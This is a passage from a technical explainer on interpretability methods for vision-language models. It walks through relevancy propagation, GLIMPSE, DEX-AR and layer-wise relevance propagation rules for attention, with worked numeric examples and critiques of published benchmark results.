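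The first rule is the familiar one. The rule for $R^{xy}$ covers information that arrived earlier from the other stream. If the word "colour" has attended to a bus patch and another word then attends to "colour", the bus patch becomes relevant to the second word too.

Cross-attention needs a normalization step first. Multiplying by gradients usually makes the accumulated values small, so the 1 that each token has for itself would dominate. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, rescale each row to sum to 1, and add the identity matrix back:

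$$\hat R^{xx}=R^{xx}-I,\qquad \bar R^{xx}_{mn}=\frac{\hat R^{xx}_{mn}}{\sum_k \hat R^{xx}_{mk}}+I_{mn}$$

In the example, the values 0.42 and 0.50 in the answer row would become about 0.46 and 0.54. Together they would then count as much as the position itself. When stream x reads from stream y, the updates are

$$R^{xy}\leftarrow R^{xy}+(\bar R^{xx})^{\top}\bar A\,\bar R^{yy},\qquad R^{xx}\leftarrow R^{xx}+\bar A R^{yx}$$

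Let x be the text and y the image. When a text token attends to an image token, $\bar R^{yy}$ spreads relevance from that image token to the other image tokens mixed into it. The update of $R^{xx}$ accounts for information that went from text to image and back.

The factor $(\bar R^{xx})^{\top}$ is harder to interpret. Chefer and colleagues include it because the text tokens already contain context from one another, but they do not explain why they transpose the matrix. With the transpose, a word gets relevance from image tokens attended to by the words it influenced, rather than by the words that influenced it.

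Which rules a model needs depends on how its streams are connected:

| Architecture | Example | Rules | Row to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of image and text | VisualBERT, LLaVA | Self-attention rule on one joint matrix | Classification token in VisualBERT, predicting position in LLaVA |
| Two streams that read from each other | LXMERT | All of them | [CLS] row of the text-to-image matrix |
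| Encoder and decoder | DETR, an object detector | All except the cross-attention update of $R^{xx}$ | Row of the detected object |

In the encoder-decoder case, the encoder does not attend to the decoder, so $R^{yx}$ stays at zero and the missing update would add nothing. The same rules also work for an assistant whose text decoder attends to the image through separate cross-attention layers. The row for the predicting position then replaces the row for the detected object.

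### What the rules leave out

In their 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues called it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores, because a head also uses value vectors and the network has other kinds of layers. The 2021 rules also leave out value vectors and feed-forward blocks, but the gradient partly accounts for their effect.

It does this most directly for the value vectors. Let $u_j$ be the value vector of token j. The output of one head at position p is $o_p=\sum_j A_{pj}u_j$, so the gradient for an attention weight is

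$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{pj}}=\frac{\partial z}{\partial o_p}\cdot u_j$$

Suppose the gradient at the head's output is (1, −0.5). A bus patch with value vector (0.4, 0.2) then gets a gradient of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and a sky patch with (1.2, −0.6) gets 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5. A token whose value vector has no effect on the logit correctly gets a score of zero, even if its attention weight is large.

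However, this measures only the effect of the whole value vector. When a later position reads from v2, the update divides the credit according to v2's row in $R$, regardless of which part of the vector the head used. If the layer 2 head in the worked example copied only the information v2 had received from v1, all of the 0.4 should go to v1, but the method would still add 0.4 to v2 and only 0.12 to v1.

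The method leaves $R$ unchanged at feed-forward blocks. These blocks don't move information between positions, so skipping them misses no paths, but they can amplify or erase information that a position has received. The gradient reflects some of this because it passes back through all the later blocks. If a feed-forward block erased what v2 had received from v1, and that information had no other path to the answer, the gradient for v2's attention to v1 would be zero. But, as with input×gradient, the gradient can miss an input that matters if small changes to a block's input barely change its output.

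The gradient gives each product its sign, but the method sets negative products to zero before it averages the heads, so all negative evidence is lost. In the table of two heads, the products for the sky are 0.02 and −0.40. Their average is −0.19, but the method gives the sky +0.01, so a patch that clearly lowered the logit for "Red" appears as very weak support for it.

### The 2021 experiments

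Chefer and colleagues tested the method on VisualBERT and LXMERT, two models that answer questions about images by classification rather than generating text. They computed relevancy maps for 10,000 random questions from the validation set of VQA, a visual question answering dataset. Then they gradually removed the image tokens, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and measured accuracy. They repeated the test with the text tokens.

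The table shows the AUC for accuracy in the image tests:

| Method | LXMERT, highest first (lower is better) | LXMERT, lowest first (higher is better) | VisualBERT, highest first (lower is better) | VisualBERT, lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy propagation | 51.10 | 63.24 | 49.90 | 68.40 |
| Their 2020 method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 49.39 | 68.19 |
| Attention in the last layer | 54.17 | 61.34 | 50.85 | 67.68 |
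| LRP in the last attention layer | 52.82 | 60.90 | 51.22 | 67.42 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention map | 59.21 | 60.08 | 63 | 65.89 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 58.41 | 67.44 |

Relevancy propagation came first in three of the four image tests, but often by a small margin. On VisualBERT, plain attention from the last layer was within one point of it in both tests. Its lead over the 2020 method on LXMERT is partly because the older method had no rules for cross-attention, so the researchers used only the last cross-attention map when testing it.

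The gap between it and methods that use attention alone was clearer in the text tests. On VisualBERT, Chefer and colleagues report an AUC of 31.66 when removing the highest-scoring words first, compared with 33.91 for the 2020 method and 36.52 for last-layer attention. On LXMERT, the two propagation methods nearly tied at 21.61 and 21.68, while last-layer attention scored 32.56.

These numbers are weak evidence of how the method performs on current assistants. LXMERT receives 36 image regions selected by an object detector, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patches. The tests also didn't include removal in random order for comparison. Accuracy never fell to zero, even with every image token removed, because the models could still guess from the question.

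The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. When they replaced $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$ with $R\leftarrow\bar A R$, the LXMERT image scores became 60.40 with the highest-scoring tokens removed first and 60.41 with the lowest-scoring removed first. The order made almost no difference, so the map no longer separated important tokens from unimportant ones. Omitting the row normalization had a much smaller effect. The lowest-first score got worse, falling from 63.24 to 62.49, while the highest-first score improved slightly, falling from 51.10 to 50.60.

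The cross-attention rules mattered more for DETR. Chefer and colleagues turned its relevancy maps into object outlines on 5,000 photographs and reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for their 2020 method. Leaving out the normalization lowered the score to 11.7. They made the test easier by requiring an overlap of only 0.2 with the true outline instead of the usual 0.5, so even with a score of 13.1 the outlines were fairly rough.

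Adding LRP back to the new method did not help. On LXMERT, one image score was unchanged and the other fell from 63.24 to 62.41. The paper therefore recommends dropping LRP, but it tested LRP only as a way to weight attention heads, so the result does not show that LRP is worse at carrying relevance through the whole network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) cites a later comparison in which LRP beat several attention-based methods, including one by the same three researchers.

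### Relevancy maps for LLaVA

*LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) adapts relevancy propagation to LLaVA-1.5-7B. In its chat window, a user can upload or edit an image, ask a question, and select a word of the answer. The tool draws the visual tokens' scores as a heat map. It can also display raw attention and a graph of possible causal links between tokens.

The tool can continue the calculation into the vision encoder, but its case study stops at the decoder's self-attention layers, on the grounds that LLaVA's training left the encoder unchanged. A frozen encoder still mixes information between patches, so the calculation still needs to cover it.

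In one example, LLaVA answered "yes, the door is open" or "yes, the door is closed" about the same photograph of a garbage truck, depending on how the question was phrased. For both "open" and "closed", the text tokens had higher relevance than the image tokens. In another example, the answer changed when a man's shirt was edited to be purple or green, but not when the question was rephrased. In that case, the image had higher relevance than the text.

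Stan and colleagues suggest that the model is easier to mislead when relevance is mostly on the text. This is plausible, but they illustrate it with chosen examples and do not measure how often it holds. The changed questions and edited photographs are better evidence than the maps because they test the model's behaviour directly. The text total also includes the 1 from the identity matrix for the predicting position itself, which is a text token. In the worked example, that entry alone would exceed the combined image score of 0.92, so it should be left out of the comparison.

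Small changes to the formula can also go unnoticed. *Concept-skill Transferability-based Data Selection for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) follows LVLM-Interpret in using relevancy maps, which it uses to study what different layers contribute, but its formula averages the products of gradient and attention without removing the negative ones. If the code does the same, the map can show negative evidence, but two negative steps on the same route multiply to a positive score.

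Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on LLaVA in *FastRM*. They trained a small network to predict relevancy maps from the decoder's final hidden states, which avoids computing gradients for every answer. Unlike some papers, *FastRM* explicitly states the one-position offset, where row j belongs to token j + 1.

One paper masked image patches for 10,000 VQA questions and asked LLaVA-1.5 to answer in at most two words. Removing the patches with the highest relevancy reduced accuracy faster than removing them in Grad-CAM's order or at random. This supports using relevancy propagation on a model that writes text, although the paper cites only the original CNN version of Grad-CAM and does not specify how it adapted that method. The predicted relevancy maps were slightly worse than the real ones at identifying the most important patches.

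In the real maps, over 90% of the image tokens scored less than 5% of the highest score. Stan and colleagues thought such concentration might indicate a correct answer, so they measured how widely scores were spread in the predicted maps. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly in 84% of the cases with concentrated maps and 59% of those with more diffuse maps, so a concentrated map is a modest sign that an answer is right.

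## Why does relevancy propagation degrade in deep decoders, and what repairs it?

Relevancy propagation adds up attention over every layer, and Chefer and colleagues tested it in 2021 on models with far fewer layers than current assistants. Shen ran it on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, whose decoder has 64 layers. The test compared its heat maps with human ones from VQA-HAT, a dataset that records which parts of an image people relied on to answer questions. The unmodified method scored below chance. Using only the last 12 layers worked much better, and GLIMPSE, Shen's own variant, did better still:

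| Method | NSS | Rank correlation | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Relevancy propagation, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Relevancy propagation, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
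| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention maps | | | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The deletion and insertion figures are averages over the first 30% of image patches, on a scale from 0 (blurred image) to 1 (intact image). With all 64 layers, relevancy propagation was about as poor as rollout at finding patches whose removal hurt the answer.

Using only the last 12 layers did not help on every measure. When Shen restored just the top 5% of patches, the 12-layer version scored −0.005, which means the model was slightly less confident than with the fully blurred image. The 64-layer version scored 0.078.

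### How relevance builds up with depth

The update $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$ only ever adds relevance. As an illustration, suppose every row of $\bar A$ sums to the same number r in every layer. Each update then multiplies the row sums of $R$ by 1 + r, so after $L$ layers they equal

$$(1+r)^L$$

With r = 0.1, that is about 3 after 12 layers and 446 after 64.

Adding layers changes which routes supply most of the relevance. Software rescales the heat map before drawing it, which removes the effect of larger values but doesn't correct this change. Routes with a single attention step contribute $L\times r$ in total, which is 1.2 for 12 layers and 6.4 for 64. Excluding the 1 that each token starts with, these direct routes supply 56% of the relevance in 12 layers but only 1.4% in 64. In the 64-layer model, an average route has about six attention steps.

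Long routes are less reliable because the method can, at each step, assign relevance to information that the position did not use. After six steps, much of the relevance may be in the wrong place.

The causal mask could make this worse. Each step leads back to an earlier position, so long routes tend to end near the start of the sequence, which includes the top rows of the image. Shen did not test for such a bias, but it might explain why the 64-layer map scored below chance rather than near it.

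The real value of r, which depends on the gradients, is also unknown. With r = 0.001, the row sums would grow by only 7% over 64 layers.

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) use a different repair in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, a study of how assistants count objects. They add the identity matrix to $\bar A$, rescale every row to sum to 1, and multiply the matrices of only the last K layers. They say the rescaling stabilizes deep products, and it does keep the numbers from growing. But it changes the heat map only where row sums differ. If all row sums are equal, as in the illustration, it just divides the whole result by $(1+r)^K$. Leaving out the early layers may therefore matter more. Sengupta and colleagues did not compare their version with the original.

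Their formula may also have a sign error. It keeps the positive gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the chosen token becomes less likely. As written, it therefore selects the attention that worked against the answer. The code may reverse the sign, but anyone implementing the method from the formula should check.

### What GLIMPSE changes

GLIMPSE keeps the product of attention and positive gradient but adds weights for heads, layers and answer tokens.

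A head gets more weight if its attention falls where the gradient is positive. Let $G^h$ be the positive products of attention and gradient for head h, and let $g^h_+$ be the positive part of its gradient. The weight is

$$w_h=\text{softmax}_h\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_{p,j} G^h_{pj}}{\sum_{p,j} (g^h_+)_{pj}}\right)$$

The fraction is the head's average attention, with each position weighted by its positive gradient. With Shen's setting of λ = 0.5, two heads with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. In a sequence of many hundreds of tokens, most attention weights are small, so the head weights will often be nearly equal.

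GLIMPSE then combines the heads into one matrix $E_l$ for layer l and rescales each row to sum to 1. This removes differences in gradient size between layers, so a separate layer weight has to restore them:

$$\alpha_l=\frac{g_l s_l}{\sum_k g_k s_k},\qquad s_l=\frac{e^{\lambda_d l}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda_d k}}$$

Here $g_l$ measures the total size of the layer's attention gradients. The second factor, $s_l$, is the depth prior, which gives later layers more weight whatever the image or answer. The relevance update becomes

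$$R\leftarrow R+\alpha_l E_l R$$

The layer weights sum to 1, so the row sums of $R$ stay below $e\approx2.72$ no matter how many layers the decoder has. The printed equations add $R$ twice in each layer, which looks like a mistake. An implementation that follows them literally would halve the weight of one-step routes relative to the identity and quarter the weight of two-step routes, so it could produce a somewhat different map.

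The last set of weights combines the maps of several answer tokens. For the image map, each token's weight is proportional to its probability multiplied by its average relevance to the prompt. These weights have no effect when we explain only one token, such as "Red".

Shen removed or changed the parts one at a time:

| Version of GLIMPSE | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, $\lambda_d$ = 0.2 | 1.014 | 0.250 |
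| Equal weights for all heads | 0.950 | 0.234 |
| No gradient-based layer weights | 0.918 | 0.213 |
| No token weights | 0.780 | 0.182 |
| No depth prior | −0.210 | −0.167 |
| $\lambda_d$ = 1.0 | 0.883 | 0.209 |
| Last 38 layers only | 1.011 | 0.247 |
| Last 20 layers only | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| Last 20 layers, no depth prior | 0.670 | 0.178 |

Without the depth prior, GLIMPSE scores almost the same as unmodified relevancy propagation. This is evidence against growing row sums as the main cause of the failure, because the remaining layer weights still sum to 1 and keep the growth below a factor of 2.72. The early layers seem to contribute misleading maps even when the row sums stay small. The gradient-based weights may also favour those layers, but Shen does not report how the weights are distributed.

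The formula for the prior shows how strongly it favours the end of the decoder. With $\lambda_d$ = 0.2 and 64 layers, the share of the last 12 is

$$\frac{1-e^{-0.2\times12}}{1-e^{-0.2\times64}}\approx0.91$$

The last 20 layers get 98% of the prior, which explains why dropping the other 44 hardly changes the score. With $\lambda_d$ = 1.0, the last three layers get about 95% of the prior, and NSS is still 0.883. The gradient-based weights can shift these shares, but GLIMPSE's "full propagation" is close to a gradual cutoff of the early layers.

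The token weights also account for part of GLIMPSE's lead. Shen averaged the token maps equally for the older methods, so the fairest comparison uses GLIMPSE without token weights. Its lead over relevancy propagation limited to the last 12 layers then shrinks from 0.42 to 0.19 in NSS and from 0.079 to 0.011 in rank correlation. The remaining lead in rank correlation is about as large as the error margins Shen reports.

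Weighting tokens by confidence can make mistakes harder to find. In one of Shen's examples, the model listed the foods in several dishes and wrongly included noodles. The heat map for "noodles" highlighted an area with nothing resembling them, but the word got little weight in the combined map because the model's confidence in it was low. Checking that word requires its separate map.

### Does favouring late layers show what the model used?

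Shen judged every change to GLIMPSE only by how well the resulting maps agreed with human attention, and reported the settings that scored best. The paper doesn't describe using a separate set of questions to choose those settings. A depth prior chosen this way makes the maps match human attention more closely, but that could happen even if the model relied on something else.

The deletion and insertion results are better evidence. GLIMPSE beats the 12-layer version on both, so its maps also identify patches that affect the model's confidence. However, Shen ran these tests only on the full method, so we cannot tell whether the depth prior contributed to the gain.

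Human attention maps did even better than GLIMPSE in all the deletion and insertion tests, although they contain no information about the model, possibly because people and the model need the same objects to answer most of these questions. A method could therefore do well by highlighting objects people consider important, without tracing the computation that led to the answer. A stricter test would use questions the model answers from unusual evidence, such as the background.

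Shen goes further, arguing that these models are not inherently misaligned with human attention. Xiaoying Xing and colleagues had found a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention on VQA-HAT, using heat maps optimized by repeated masking, whereas GLIMPSE reached +0.25. The argument is partly circular because the settings behind the +0.25 were the ones that agreed best with people. As Shen acknowledges, the two studies also used different models and possibly different questions.

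Strongly favouring late layers can miss evidence that entered the text earlier, as can computing Grad-CAM at a late layer. If the word "colour" attends to the bus in layer 10 of 64, that layer gets about four millionths of the depth prior's weight, so the route is practically absent from the map.

It is also unclear whether other models need the same repair. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested relevancy propagation mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, which has a 36-layer decoder. The model was asked to point to described objects in 800 images, and the heat maps were scored on whether they were bright at the points it chose. Relevancy propagation had an NSS of 0.33 with all layers and −0.15 with only the last one, so the earlier layers helped here. The paper did not test propagation through only the last 12 layers, which might have scored higher than either.

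In a deletion test, *AnswerMap* covered an eighth of the image and counted how often a correct answer changed:

| Region removed | TextVQA (reading text in images) | GQA (objects and their relations) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest relevancy, all layers | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Highest attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Highest rollout score | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Highest occlusion score | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

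Occlusion covers one cell at a time and measures the change in the answer, which resembles the deletion test, so its high scores are not surprising. But unmodified relevancy propagation also did far better than random removal, which would be unlikely if depth alone had ruined it.

The useful layers may be at a different depth in this model. In *AnswerMap*, the correlation between the centre of each attention map and the point the model chose was 0.22 at layer 15 and −0.04 at the last layer. The evidence is mixed, because layer 15 did slightly worse than the last layer on NSS. But GLIMPSE's depth prior, at its setting of 0.2, would give layer 15 less than 2% of the last layer's weight. It is therefore worth trying several settings when applying GLIMPSE to another model and comparing them with a deletion test.

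### How DEX-AR avoids long routes

DEX-AR, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, computes relevance separately at each layer instead of passing it from layer to layer. It uses the logit lens, which applies the decoder's output layer to the vector at the predicting position after each layer l, giving a logit $z^l$ for the answer token. DEX-AR then takes the gradient of $z^l$ with respect to the attention map of layer l only, so no gradient has to pass through the rest of the decoder.

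For visual token i, the score is

$$L_i=\sum_l\sum_h c_{lh}\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial z^l}{\partial A^{lh}_{ti}}\Big)$$

The weight $c_{lh}$ filters the heads. It equals the head's largest gradient for a visual token minus its largest gradient for a text token, or zero if the difference is negative. If a head's gradients are 0.9 for the bus, 0.4 for the shop and 0.3 for the highest text token, its weight is 0.6, so it adds 0.54 to the bus and 0.24 to the shop. A head whose largest gradient is 0.5 for a visual token and 0.7 for a text token has a weight of zero and adds nothing.

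DEX-AR's formula does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight. A sky patch with a gradient of 1.5 therefore outscores a bus patch with a gradient of 0.3, even if the head gives the bus a weight of 0.67 and the sky a weight of 0.001. The score estimates how much the logit would rise if the head attended more to a patch, which can differ greatly from what the patch contributed.

DEX-AR also uses only the predicting position's row of each attention map, so it misses information about the bus that arrives through the word "colour". It avoids the build-up by leaving out such indirect paths, but tracing them is one of relevancy propagation's main advantages.

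The intermediate logits are another approximation. The decoder never uses them, and in early layers the vector at the predicting position may not yet represent a possible answer. A patch that raises the early logit for "Red" may not affect the final one.

For longer answers, DEX-AR applies a similar filter to whole tokens. It compares a token's largest visual gradient with its largest text gradient, across all heads and layers, and drops the token if the text gradient is larger. In one answer, the model wrote "suitcase" as "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted the suitcases, and the filter removed "case", which the model could complete from the text. But if an answer has only one token and its text gradient is larger, the filter leaves a blank map, even if the image also mattered.

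### Removing pixels in DEX-AR's order

Bousselham and colleagues tested DEX-AR on four models with different designs. BakLLaVA resembles LLaVA-1.5 but uses Mistral-7B as its language model. PaliGemma lets image and prompt tokens attend to each other in both directions, and Florence-2 has a separate decoder that reads the image through cross-attention. The researchers removed up to 90% of the pixels from 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the perplexity of the correct answer.

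In each cell below, the first number is for removing the highest-scoring pixels first, where higher is better. The second is for removing the lowest-scoring pixels first, where lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA | PaliGemma | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.17 / 1.01 | 11.47 / 4.36 | 1.71 / 1.45 | 0.78 / 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.43 / 1.10 | 7.49 / 4.39 | 1.74 / 0.87 | Not tested |
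| Relevancy propagation | 2.06 / 1.03 | 11.15 / 4.07 | 1.71 / 1.44 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Attn×Grad | 1.94 / 1.00 | 12.60 / 3.74 | 1.74 / 1.32 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| DEX-AR | 2.31 / 0.96 | 18.10 / 2.48 | 2.71 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.78 |

DEX-AR has the best first number on every model. Its lead is large on BakLLaVA and PaliGemma, but on LLaVA-1.5 it is only slightly ahead of raw attention. On PaliGemma, Grad-CAM does slightly better when the lowest-scoring pixels are removed first, although the paper's text swaps the two values.

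The paper's formula defines the score as the area under the perplexity ratio from 0% to 90% pixel removal. If removing pixels had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the score would be 0.9. All the Florence-2 scores are below 0.9, so masking made the correct answer slightly more likely on average, which makes the test hard to interpret for this model.

The same problem affects the results on 1,000 questions from VQAv2, a later version of the VQA dataset. When the highest-scoring pixels were removed first, DEX-AR and relevancy propagation tied at 0.93 on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.97 on Florence-2. On PaliGemma, DEX-AR scored 0.95 and relevancy propagation 0.94. Most of these values are so close to 0.9 that we can learn very little from a difference of 0.01. DEX-AR did better on BakLLaVA, with 1.13.

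The comparison with relevancy propagation may also be unfair. Bousselham and colleagues' formula sums the attention heads, whereas Chefer and colleagues average them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, summing can make each layer's contribution up to 32 times larger and give long routes much more weight. If the code follows the formula, this baseline degrades more with depth than the original method would.

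### Why the overlap tests rank the methods differently

Bousselham and colleagues also asked the models to classify photographs from PascalVOC, a dataset with outlines of the objects. The cells show soft-IoU, IoU at the best threshold and the energy pointing game, all in percent:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA | PaliGemma | Florence-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 2.0 / 19.1 / 16.0 | 2.0 / 19.6 / 16.8 | 4.1 / 20.4 / 16.6 | 8.4 / 21.2 / 20.5 |
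| Grad-CAM | 10.2 / 28.9 / 19.3 | 8.2 / 24.4 / 24.8 | 8.4 / 22.6 / 27.0 | Not tested |
| Relevancy propagation | 1.6 / 21.0 / 17.1 | 1.6 / 21.1 / 17.1 | 4.6 / 21.1 / 18.0 | 9.7 / 21.2 / 18.9 |
| Attn×Grad | 5.1 / 24.2 / 26.6 | 5.1 / 24.2 / 26.3 | 6.6 / 23.3 / 23.5 | 9.4 / 23.9 / 23.2 |
| DEX-AR | 17.7 / 36.3 / 27.8 | 17.0 / 35.9 / 26.3 | 15.3 / 23.6 / 20.4 | 17.1 / 32.5 / 24.5 |

On LLaVA-1.5, Grad-CAM beats relevancy propagation on soft-IoU, 10.2 to 1.6, but loses in the ImageNet test, 1.43 to 2.06. This is partly because soft-IoU penalizes maps with only a few bright cells. If an object covers 100 of 576 cells, a map that scores two of those cells 1 and everything else 0 has a soft-IoU of only 2%, even though both cells are on the object. A useless map that scores every cell 1 gets 17%. Relevancy maps for LLaVA tend to be very concentrated, so their low soft-IoU does not necessarily mean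 they highlight the wrong place.

On BakLLaVA, DEX-AR's soft-IoU is more than triple that of Attn×Grad, but the share of the score inside the outlines is 26.3% for both. Much of the improvement in soft-IoU may therefore come from broader highlights. On PaliGemma, DEX-AR's share is 20.4%, well below Grad-CAM's 27.0%, even though the paper's text describes DEX-AR as keeping its lead on that model.

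Relevancy propagation's IoU is close to 21% on all four models, which is suspiciously uniform. If the lowest threshold counts nearly the whole image as the object, IoU roughly equals the object's share of the image. A poor map could then score about 21% on any model if objects fill that much of the image on average, but the paper does not report that average.

Bousselham and colleagues also tested what DEX-AR's parts contribute. On LLaVA-1.5, using only the last layer lowered IoU from 36.3% to 33.1%, keeping negative gradients lowered it to 31.6%, and doing both lowered it to 24.5%. The last-layer version still beat every older method in the table, so combining layers explains only part of the advantage. On PaliGemma, all versions scored between 22.8% and 23.6%.

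They tested the token filter with constructed answers such as "I see a bus as well as a car". Without filtering, 45% of the explanation's total score belonged to the object words. The head filter raised this to 63%, and both filters together raised it to 95%. This shows that the token filter can separate object words from filler, at least in such simple sentences. These percentages don't measure whether the maps for "bus" and "car" highlight the right parts of the photograph.

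DEX-AR's errors can be hard to tell from the model's. In one example, the map for a train highlighted the tracks more than the train, and maps for boats often included sky and water. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate these backgrounds with the objects. That is plausible, but DEX-AR can also highlight patches the model barely attended to. Covering the train in one copy of the photograph and the tracks in another would show which one the model needs to answer "train".

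## How does layer-wise relevance propagation get through attention?

Relevancy propagation and its repairs use attention maps and account for the rest of the network only through the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the logit for "Red" and works backward through every layer, dividing it among that layer's inputs until it reaches the visual tokens. Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for image classifiers without attention, so transformers needed additional rules. The two main variants, CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) and AttnLRP (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024), differ mainly in how they treat attention.

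### Dividing a logit among inputs

The shares that LRP hands back are called relevances. Ideally, their total stays the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\dots=z$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of the i-th number in layer l, and $z$ is the logit. This property, called conservation, puts relevance on the same scale as the logit, so if "Red" has a logit of 18, a patch with a relevance of 2 accounts for a ninth of it. Conservation doesn't make a map correct, though, because a rule that always assigned all the relevance to the first input would also satisfy it.

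Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which compute each output as $y_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, sometimes plus a bias. The ε-rule shares an output's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{y_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(y_j)}\,R_j$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1, the output is 2. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output relevance of 1 in proportion to these contributions, giving 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second. The negative score preserves evidence against the answer, which relevancy propagation would discard.

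The small number ε matters when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 leave an output of only 0.1, so without ε, a relevance of 1 would be split into 30 and −29. With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 15 and −14.5, but they sum to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Real implementations use a much smaller ε, which only prevents division by almost zero. A bias also takes a share of the relevance, and LRP doesn't pass that share on to any input.

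Activation functions such as GELU and SiLU have one input and one output, so the identity rule passes the relevance back unchanged. This avoids the zero scores that input×gradient gives where a function is flat. In the earlier example, where the logit is the smaller of $x_1+x_2$ and 1 and both inputs are 1, LRP passes the logit back through the cap unchanged, and the ε-rule gives each input 0.5.

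LRP is closely related to input×gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that the two give the same scores in a linear layer without ε. They differ only where the network is nonlinear, so what LRP adds depends on the rules used there. Both LRP variants treat normalization layers much like linear ones. Attention is harder because it multiplies two variables and applies a softmax.

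### Sharing relevance between attention weights and values

Entry k of an attention head's output at position p is

$$o_{pk}=\sum_j A_{pj}\,u_{jk}$$

where, as before, $A_{pj}$ is an attention weight, and $u_{jk}$ is entry k of token j's value vector. Both factors depend on the input. If we apply the ε-rule to the values as though the weights were fixed, and then to the weights as though the values were fixed, each receives the full relevance and the total doubles.

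CP-LRP avoids this by treating the attention weights as constants. All the relevance goes to the values:

$$R(u_{jk})=\sum_p \frac{A_{pj}u_{jk}}{o_{pk}+\varepsilon}\,R(o_{pk}),\qquad R(A_{pj})=0$$

AttnLRP gives half to each factor:

$$R(u_{jk})=\sum_p \frac{A_{pj}u_{jk}}{2\,o_{pk}+\varepsilon}\,R(o_{pk}),\qquad R(A_{pj})=\sum_k \frac{A_{pj}u_{jk}}{2\,o_{pk}+\varepsilon}\,R(o_{pk})$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Setting either factor to zero makes the product zero, so both factors get equal credit.

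Suppose an attention head gives a bus patch weight 0.731 and a sky patch weight 0.269. Their value vectors have a single entry each, 1.64 for the bus and 0.74 for the sky. The weighted values are about 1.2 and 0.2, so the head's output is 1.4, and we set its relevance to 1.4 as well. CP-LRP assigns all of this relevance to the values, 1.2 to the bus and 0.2 to the sky. AttnLRP splits it equally between the values and the attention weights, so the bus value and its weight get 0.6 each, and the sky value and its weight get 0.1 each.

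The halving compounds over several layers. In an earlier example, the bus added 2.5 to the logit for "Red", 2.0 of it through the word "colour" and 0.5 directly. If the rest of the model were linear, CP-LRP would keep these amounts. AttnLRP's value path would keep half of the direct contribution (0.25 of the 0.5) and a quarter of the indirect one (0.5 of the 2.0), because the indirect contribution passed through two attention steps. Some of the remaining relevance can return through the attention weights, but AttnLRP tends to reduce the relevance of long routes, whereas in relevancy propagation they can dominate the map.

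### What happens at the softmax

CP-LRP passes no relevance through the softmax, so the queries and keys receive none. This leaves out part of how an assistant answers a question. For example, the word "colour" may help only through a query that steers attention to the bus, and CP-LRP assigns the word no relevance for that effect.

AttnLRP continues from the attention weights to the scores that produced them. If $x_i$ is a score before the softmax and $s_i$ is the resulting weight, the rule is

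$$R(x_i)=x_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets compares the relevance that a token's weight received with what it would have received if relevance simply followed attention. In the example, the scores are 2 and 1, and the incoming relevances are 0.6 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7:

$$\text{bus: } 2\,(0.6-0.731\times0.7)=0.177,\qquad \text{sky: } 1\,(0.1-0.269\times0.7)=-0.088$$

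The sky gets a negative score because the attention weights have to sum to 1, so attention to the sky takes weight away from the bus, whose value adds more to the output.

The two results sum to only 0.088, so 0.612 of the original 0.7 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias term. The softmax spreads its weight equally over the tokens even when all the scores are zero, so the scores don't account for all of the output. This fits the example, where setting both scores to zero would make the weights 0.5 each and the head's output 1.19 instead of 1.4. The scores therefore account for about 0.2 of the output, and half of that is 0.1, close to the 0.088 that the rule passes back.

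The next step is another product, because each score comes from a query multiplied by a key. AttnLRP again gives half to each. The totals for the head are then:

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Bus patch | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Sky patch | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Predicting position, through its query | 0 | 0.04 |
| Absorbed at the softmax | 0 | 0.61 |

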